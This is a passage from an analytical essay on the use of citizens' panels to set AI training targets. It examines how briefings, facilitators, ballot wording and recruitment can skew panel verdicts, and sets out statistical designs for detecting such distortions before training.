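More than half of the proposals come from a forum that Meta held about a product it sells. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model's influence is especially concerning if it departs from a poll in the developer's favour. But if the forum's briefing favoured the industry, a model that also favoured the industry would not depart from the poll. The result for the political proposals does not depend on that forum.

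Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose briefing materials from a "view from nowhere", and they do not recommend training models to match the benchmark. If a developer trained a model on a panel's verdict and then used the same panel to check the model's influence, it would be especially likely to miss a skew, because the same error would be in both the training target and the test.

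### Could a model shape the next panel?

If a model changes its users' views, it may also change the public from which the next panel comes. Let *m* be the share of the public who would support the explain-then-help answer after a fair deliberation, and let *b* be the panel's skew. If training reproduces the verdict exactly, the model gives that answer in *m* + *b* of cases. Suppose the public then moves a fraction *γ* of the way towards the model's behaviour before the next panel meets. Public support becomes

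*m*′ = *m* + *γb*

With a skew of 8 points and a *γ* of 0.1, one panel raises public support by 0.8 points. If every panel has the same skew, support rises by 8 points after ten panels and keeps rising until the verdict is unanimous. When a model only facilitates panels, the public's views stay fixed and each new panel's verdict is pulled back towards them, but here the public's views shift as well, so nothing counters the drift.

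Amplification in training would speed this up. Suppose the public begins evenly divided, each panel is skewed by 5 points, and the developer trains an even-handed model on the panel's rankings alone at *β* = 0.1. The first model would give the answer 88 per cent of the time. Public support would rise to 53.8 per cent after the first panel, 58.2 after the second and 62.3 after the third. A fourth convener could then run a fair panel and find a clear majority produced by the earlier skew.

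DeliberationBench supports only the first step in this story, that a short conversation can change people's views, including their views about how chatbots should behave. It measured those views right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the change would last until another panel met. It also didn't test whether people move towards what a model itself does. A user who gets quick help with a medicine might come to think that chatbots should always help, or might have a bad experience and conclude the opposite.

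The rest is conjecture, including the value of *γ*. Opinions were more spread out after the conversations, which hints at a different outcome. If models mostly tell people what they want to hear, they may strengthen existing disagreements instead of drawing everyone towards one answer. Deliberation might also undo some of the model's influence, since panel members would meet people who had reached other conclusions.

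### Who would want to capture a panel?

A panel becomes worth influencing once its verdict controls a popular product. If a panel of 100 set a rule for 900 million weekly users, each member would in effect decide for nine million of them. Changing thirteen votes would reverse the imagined 62 to 38 majority.

A lottery makes it hard to lobby the members in advance, so an interested group would find it easier to influence the people who write the question, choose the witnesses or run the discussion. Spada and Vreeland warned that such groups might hijack facilitation. On the medicines question, a drug manufacturer might want the chatbot to discourage people from stopping treatment, and the developer might want whichever answer keeps users or avoids lawsuits.

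Software suppliers can also introduce bias. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control the tools that AI-supported deliberation depends on. Public bodies often lack the staff to inspect those tools and give up or neglect their right to audit them. No international scheme certifies the tools, although election technology has monitoring standards. A supplier could therefore change how a program summarises opinions without the convener noticing, whether or not it meant to favour one side.

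Governments can bypass the panel. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow development, and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several of them. A government with that much leverage could press a developer to keep a question off the panel's agenda or to ignore the panel's answer.

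Austin doubts that the industry's own safety body would be an adequate safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Nobody would supervise the new authority, whereas a federal agency supervises the brokers' body.

These arguments are about incentives and don't describe a panel that someone has captured. The incentive to capture one has probably been small so far, because companies have kept the right to reject whatever the public recommends. Giving up that right would make panels most worth holding, but it would also increase the incentive to capture them.

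### Landemore's case for an independent assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes taking the convener's role away from companies. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down, but each company and each country fears that if it slows down, its rivals will carry on.

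Landemore and Tang compare this to a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 3. With one partner, a hunter should stay if he thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the partner will. This threshold rises with the number of partners, and with five who decide independently, he needs to be about 79 per cent sure of each.

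On this view, the companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. To get it, they need a way to verify what each of them does and a witness they all believe. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but Landemore and Tang argue that they can't reassure a laboratory's rivals if the laboratory engaged them and they judge it by its own risk thresholds. A body that belongs to no company or country might be able to reassure those rivals.

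Landemore's August essay is closer to the question of training targets, because it proposes a global constitution for AI in three stages:

1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, and produce a draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their results to a final global assembly, for which the United Nations would be the natural convener.

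She wants to begin with company platforms because no public body can reach so many people so quickly. As evidence that this is practical, she cites an exercise in which an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

That first stage is hard to reconcile with independence. Companies would use their own models to interview their customers about AI and then write the draft that everyone else discusses. Landemore concedes much of this. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and less moral diversity. She suggests having several models debate the draft but admits that a few laboratories would still control them all. People in the later stages could replace the draft, but the evidence on framing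 gives some reason to doubt that they would notice everything it left out.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are good at setting values and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents or choosing an emergency response. This objection limits Landemore's proposal but does not defeat it, because an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave engineers to establish whether a laboratory had exceeded it. Members would then depend on those engineers.

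*Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies* (Youngs, 2026) points out that assemblies have spread across Europe while measures of democracy have stagnated or worsened in many places. *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* (Welp, 2026) likewise argues that minipublics are not a way to restore trust. Neither argument shows that assemblies give bad advice, and democracy might have declined further without them. But Landemore and Tang need rival governments to trust the assembly, and setting it up won't by itself ensure that they do.

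The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the attention that researchers, including Landemore, give to lotteries and deliberation, and recommends studying lasting democratic publics instead. The Irish case partly supports this objection. The assembly made its recommendation on abortion in 2017 but had other subjects to consider, and parties, campaigners and voters carried the change through. A global assembly on AI would have few such allies, and someone else would have to monitor the companies after it disbanded.

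A panel on AI can be held without a company in charge. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how a Swiss university brought together 40 citizens in November 2025, who made 20 proposals. Getting a developer to act on such proposals is harder, because an assembly independent of companies and governments has no power over either. This is the most serious problem for Landemore's plan. The Irish assembly had influence because the state had set it up and parliament took up its report.

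Landemore expects her constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke although no court enforces it. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research, computer chips or diplomatic goodwill. However, only companies and governments could impose most of those penalties, and she acknowledges that many signatories of the declaration violate it daily. A developer that accepted the constitution would still write the training data, so the assembly would need independent access to the model to check whether its verdict had changed anything.

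## How can distortions be measured and reduced before training?

An organiser can measure many of these distortions before training, but has to build the comparisons into the panel from the start. If every member reads the same briefing, no later analysis can show what they would have concluded from a different one. A test programme could follow these six steps in order.

| Step | What it can detect | Main cost | What it misses |
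|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign facilitators at random and record who ran which table | Differences between facilitators | Many facilitators, each running several tables | Habits they all share |
| 2. Give parallel panels different but defensible briefings | The effect of choosing one set of evidence over another | More than a thousand participants | Anything all the briefings leave out |
| 3. Split the final ballot by wording | The effect of the last question members read | A second ballot form | Framing that shaped the earlier discussion |
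| 4. Survey people who declined | Differences of opinion between volunteers and others | A short paid survey | People who refuse the survey too |
| 5. Have separate teams turn the same verdict into principles | The drafters' influence | Extra staff time | Assumptions that both teams share |
| 6. Train small models on the variants | Whether a difference survives training | Computing time for repeated runs | Behaviour found only in larger models |

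### Varying the facilitator, the briefing and the ballot

The nearest precedent for measuring these distortions is a trial in American health policy. Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of deliberation or to a control group that only read the materials. In 76 groups, 961 people discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, whatever the evidence showed. Knowledge scores rose by 12.3 percentage points among those who deliberated and by 8.1 among those who only read. But the trial can't show which feature of deliberation made a difference, because the four formats differed in length, use of experts and means of communication, whereas a test for distortion has to change one feature at a time.

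Carman and colleagues worried that facilitators' styles would vary, so they wrote a step-by-step guide for each format. After every session, facilitators filled in a form explaining any departure from the guide. An organiser could do both, and if the results from one facilitator's tables differ from the rest, the forms may show why.

Most panels have too few tables to detect facilitators' influence reliably. If facilitators account for a third of the variation between tables, a standard significance test would detect their influence only about 18 per cent of the time with six facilitators running two tables each. With 28 facilitators running four tables each, the test would detect it more than 95 per cent of the time.

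For the briefing comparison, two people could each write a briefing that the convener would be willing to use on its own, and check each other's facts. The organiser needs more than one panel per briefing, because panels given the same briefing can still disagree. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) held two five-day juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, with the same materials, presentations and facilitators. The juries voted similarly on three of four uses of AI, but on the fourth, recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the same one.

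If those juries had read different briefings, an organiser might easily have blamed the briefings for the gap. If the jurors were independent, chance would produce a gap that large on a given question about 2 per cent of the time, and on at least one of four questions about 7 per cent of the time. The real figures are probably higher, since jurors who have talked for five days are not independent.

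Another group could read a briefing without discussing it. A Michigan study of people aged 50 and over, *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, included such a group. The researchers assigned 212 people to a day of education and discussion, posted the experts' slides to another 141, and gave the remaining 150 only a survey. This design lets an organiser tell whether a briefing's slant influences people when they read it or only when they discuss it. Grönlund and Herne point out in *Experimental methods* that a control group may also talk freely or write down ideas alone, and that the choice determines what the comparison measures.

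The split ballot is the easiest test to run. Half the members at each table could answer "Should the assistant withhold help until the user has spoken to a doctor?" and the other half "Should the assistant help a user who has not spoken to a doctor?" Yes to one means no to the other, so the two halves should reach the same verdict. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the developer should not treat either result as the panel's settled view.

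### How many people does a briefing test need?

Suppose about half the members support the explain-then-help answer, and the organiser wants to detect a 10-point difference between two briefings. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which means that a real difference of the chosen size would be statistically significant four times out of five. If people answer independently, the number needed for each briefing is

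*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² = 392

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly divided.

People at the same table influence one another, so each adds less information than an independent respondent would. With ten people per table and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 568 people for each briefing, or 1,136 in total. The same assumptions also determine the smallest difference that events of other sizes could reliably detect.

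| Total participants, half with each briefing | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50 | 48 points |
| 100 | 34 points |
| 200 | 24 points |
| 526 | 15 points |
| 1,136 | 10 points |

An assembly of 50 to 200 people is far too small to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two briefings. With 100 members, the organiser would have only about a 13 per cent chance of detecting it, so finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence that the briefings had the same effect. Participedia, an online collection of participation cases, describes a larger deliberative poll of 526 people. If the organisers had split those participants between two briefings, they could have reliably detected only a difference of 15 points or more.

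The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Carman and colleagues found correlations mostly below 0.02, which would reduce the requirement to about 463 people per briefing. They considered these correlations negligible and did not adjust for them, but ignoring a correlation of 0.02 in groups of twelve makes standard errors about 10 per cent too small. If the people at each table have to agree on a text, the correlation might be 0.1, and the organiser would then need about 745 people per briefing.

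Pooling twelve panels of 100 or six of 200 would supply enough people if every panel included tables with each briefing and tables influenced only their own members. But members talk at lunch, and facts from one briefing would reach tables that had read the other. Giving each panel a single briefing prevents this but can require more people, because members of a panel also share plenary sessions. If these sessions create a correlation of just 0.01 between people at different tables, the requirement with panels of 100 rises from 568 to about 921 people per briefing.

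A large online event may be more practical. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants, enough for the basic design. Van der Veer and colleagues paid each juror £525, including expenses, for five days. At that rate, meeting in person would cost about £600,000 for 1,136 people, excluding room hire and facilitators. About 75 per cent of the people Carman and colleagues recruited took part. With the same turnout, an organiser would need about 1,515 recruits to get 1,136 participants and, if 4 per cent of those invited accepted, nearly 38,000 invitations.

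The organiser can test for distortions with fewer members in two ways. The first is to adjust for members' opinions before the event, which predict much of how they vote afterwards. If the correlation is 0.6, this reduces the number needed for each briefing by 36 per cent, from 568 to about 364. The second is to use the same members in several tests, since each member has one facilitator, reads one briefing and fills in one version of the ballot. Each facilitator should run tables with both briefings, so that an unusually persuasive facilitator doesn't favour either briefing.

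With 20 questions on the ballot, the answers to one will probably appear to depend on the briefing by chance alone. The organiser should therefore name the main question in advance and treat surprising results on the others as reasons for another test.

### Asking the people who said no

To study recruitment bias, the convener could offer a small payment to a random sample of people who declined to join the panel if they answer its main question. Suppose 500 receive the offer and 200 reply, evenly divided, while 62.5 per cent of the volunteers were in favour. That gap would be a clear warning that the volunteers may not represent those who declined. But the other 300 declined again, so support among all 500 could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

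Surveying people early records the opinions of those who later drop out. The Michigan researchers contacted 2,402 eligible people by telephone, and 700 agreed to take part. Of these, 503 completed a survey before the researchers assigned them to groups. When 52 of the 212 people assigned to the discussion day failed to attend, the researchers already had their opinions. They did not have the opinions of the 1,702 people who refused at the start.

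The questionnaire should also ask for reasons. Weighting can adjust the final count if too few opponents came, but it can't add their arguments to a discussion that has already happened. If the convener surveys people who declined to take part before the panel meets, someone can read their reasons aloud to the members.

### From the verdict to a trained model

After the panel votes, two teams that have no contact with each other could each turn the verdict into a list of principles. Models could then apply each list to the same few hundred medical questions, and their answers could be compared. Comparing the wording of the lists would reveal little, since different sentences can have the same effect.

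*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable check in which models from several companies apply one constitution to real conversations. An AI tool traces each disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models must come from different companies because related models share biases and may agree even when the text is ambiguous. If the models disagree while applying one team's list, that list is probably unclear. If they agree on each list but the two lists lead to different answers, the drafters have changed the verdict.

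Even long documents that companies have revised many times contain contradictions or ambiguities. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found thousands of them by generating more than 300,000 queries that set principles against each other.

The teams should also write down the reasons for each principle, because reasons can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the original subject. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications contained the same preferences about cheese, but one explained them by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. After fine-tuning on identical conversations about cheese, the first model came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and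 transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Two teams might agree that the chatbot should explain the risks and then help, but one might justify this by an adult's right to decide and the other by the difficulty of seeing a doctor. The resulting models could respond quite differently to a wealthy user or a question about surgery.

Groups outside the large companies can train small models on the variants. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eleven constitutions of about ten statements each. To compare the results, they repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen, and had another model judge which it had adopted. This test could distinguish two similar constitutions, one about human flourishing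 and one about love. Training also raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of traits from 0.44 to 0.87, which is some evidence that a result from one small model will hold in another.

However, a test of character can miss the issue that divided the panel. When the researchers asked one of the models where to buy steroids, the five versions they show (caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic) all declined, but in very different tones. For the medicine question, the organiser should count how often each model helps, both in the cases the panel discussed and in others, such as hay fever tablets.

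Each variant also needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. Li and colleagues used four for their main comparisons. If the share of replies that help has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, four runs per variant give a margin of error of about 5 points for the difference between two variants. The organiser should use the developer's actual training settings as far as possible, since these determine how strongly a close vote affects behaviour. A small model may still amplify a skew more or less than the model people will use.

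It may help to compare the lists on existing models first. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, started high and barely changed, but scores for autonomy and justice changed much more. The dispute over stopping a medicine is largely about autonomy, so the wording of a principle may matter more there than on most medical questions.

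### Safeguards that experiments support

Experiments support using facilitators who keep their opinions to themselves and, less directly, using opposing experts and confidential ballots. The case for letting members reframe the question, publishing dissent and returning drafted principles to the panel rests mainly on practice guidance. The OECD based its principles on its collection of cases, earlier standards, the advice of 14 practitioners and academics, and a three-week public consultation. This is a good way to collect experience, but it can't show how much any one rule reduces distortion.

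The evidence for having facilitators withhold their views comes mainly from the experiment in Tanzania. The experiment by Farrar and colleagues that Spada and Vreeland cite suggests that it matters less whether the facilitator is active or passive. Facilitation also lacks agreed standards, as von Schneidemesser, Stasiak and Oppold complain in *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes*. In their small comparison in Magdeburg, the group without a facilitator produced the most output but was the least satisfied with it, so removing the facilitator has drawbacks too.

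A script can make facilitators more alike and the verdict less accurate. Without a script, the twelve facilitators in the earlier example added a typical error of 2.9 points. A script might reduce the standard deviation of their leans from 10 points to 3 but give them a shared lean of 4. The error would then be √(4² + 3²/12), or about 4.1 points, although the tables would look far more consistent. To reduce this risk, two people could write separate scripts, and an organiser could assign them to tables at random. If the scripts lean in different directions, some of the error cancels out, and a gap between the two sets of tables would suggest that the scripts may be shifting the results.

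The evidence for using opposing experts comes mostly from experiments with written arguments, such as the one in which Druckman and Nelson brought together readers of different articles. Live witnesses may differ more in charm and fluency than two articles do. Involve's *Generative learning*, part of a British standard for citizens' assemblies, says organisers should brief witnesses to support the discussion, not lead it. That might limit a forceful speaker's advantage, though nobody has shown that it does.

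Longer briefings leave room for more of the opposing case but may deter people with little spare time. In the trial by Carman and colleagues, attendance was 74 per cent for the twenty-hour panel, 75 per cent for the two-hour meeting and 68 per cent for each of the two formats spread over several sessions. These figures cannot rule out that long events deter people, because the researchers assigned people only to formats they had already said they would accept. Attendance was 79 per cent among graduates and 68 per cent among people with no education beyond high school. An organiser could test whether length deters people by randomly stating one of two lengths in each invitation and comparing who accepts.

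Confidential ballots prevent a facilitator from misreporting the vote and let members disagree without embarrassment. They don't undo persuasion, as the secret votes at Yale showed. In the Finnish experiment *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, secret ballots and common statements led to similar changes of opinion, but 135 participants may have been too few to detect a moderate difference between the two methods. Since writing a statement seemed to help members learn, a panel could draft one together and then vote in private.

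### Reframing, dissent and what to publish

Members can challenge a bad question only if the convener lets them change it. newDemocracy's *Learnings from Geelong* (2022), a note from an Australian organisation that runs panels, recommends a question that has clear limits but leaves members room to explore. In its example, residents of Geelong, whose council had been dismissed, considered how they wanted a future council to represent them. An equivalent for the medicine panel might be "Some users tell the assistant that they plan to stop taking a medicine. What should it do?" The organisers in Geelong thought their question worked extremely well, but they had no comparison group that was given a different question.

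If every panel rewrites its question, an organiser cannot compare the panels. One solution is to keep a few fixed questions on the confidential ballot and let members add their own questions and recommendations. A panel that thinks the fixed questions are misguided can say so in its report, and the developer can still test whether the briefing or wording affected the answers.

Outsiders need enough information to check a panel for these distortions, and most organisers don't provide it. Thomas, Sims and colleagues (*CJCheck Stage 1*, 2016) drew up a 17-item reporting checklist and applied it to 38 published citizens' juries on health. None reported every item, and on average they reported about nine.

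| Item | Juries that reported it |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 84% |
| How organisers chose the experts | 45% |
| Facilitator's role and experience | 45% |
| Materials given to jurors | 26% |
| Experts' presentations | 5% |

None of the items they considered covered vote margins or minority views. The margin is essential for a training target because a reader who knows only that a rule passed can't tell whether a small skew could have reversed the result. Roberts, in *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, also wants organisers to publish how they chose witnesses and overseers, the witnesses' demographic mix, and any barriers that kept experts from taking part.

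A developer's report should add the results for each facilitator, briefing and ballot wording, the reasons the minority gave, every change that staff made to the text, and the training data that came from it. A vote of nine to one at a single table could expose the dissenter, so releasing totals for each facilitator would protect individuals better than releasing results for each table. Standards for panels on AI are not yet settled. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public assemblies on the subject, was holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit, which could include such a list of what to report.

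Someone also has to check the report against what happened. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, turned the OECD's evaluation criteria into a participant survey, a transcript analysis and a document review, and tried these on their own 28-member jury on AI in healthcare. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* treat independent evaluation as the most reliable kind. A company with a stake in the panel's answer has an especially good reason to pay for it.

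### Returning the principles to the panel

The OECD wants panel members to have the final say over their recommendations. A panel that sets training targets should have the same say over the drafted principles, because a small change of wording may affect thousands of replies. No experiment described here tests whether this reduces distortion, but it costs little compared with the panel itself.

Members should see how the draft would work in practice as well as read it. The organiser could train a small model on the draft and show them its replies to 20 or 30 users, including some in situations the members never discussed. Someone who approved "Tell users to see a doctor before helping them stop a medicine" might object when the model sends a user to a doctor before helping them stop taking hay fever tablets. The organiser should also ask the 38 who opposed the majority whether the draft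 describes their objection fairly, even if they still reject the rule.

Asking the same panel about new cases makes sense only if its judgement is reasonably stable. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened online juries on similar cases, changing members' pseudonyms so that they did not realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. This is encouraging, but a panel that returns after a month may have lost some members, and those who come back may be the ones most satisfied with the result.

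Tired members may also approve any draft that reads well. An organiser could test this by giving some members a version with one principle altered, such as "all medicines" in place of "antidepressants", then revealing the change before the binding vote. If few people notice, the approval means little, and members need more time or clearer examples. Even careful approval can't correct the original verdict, because members whose briefing left out the risks of stopping a medicine abruptly will probably approve a principle that omits those risks.
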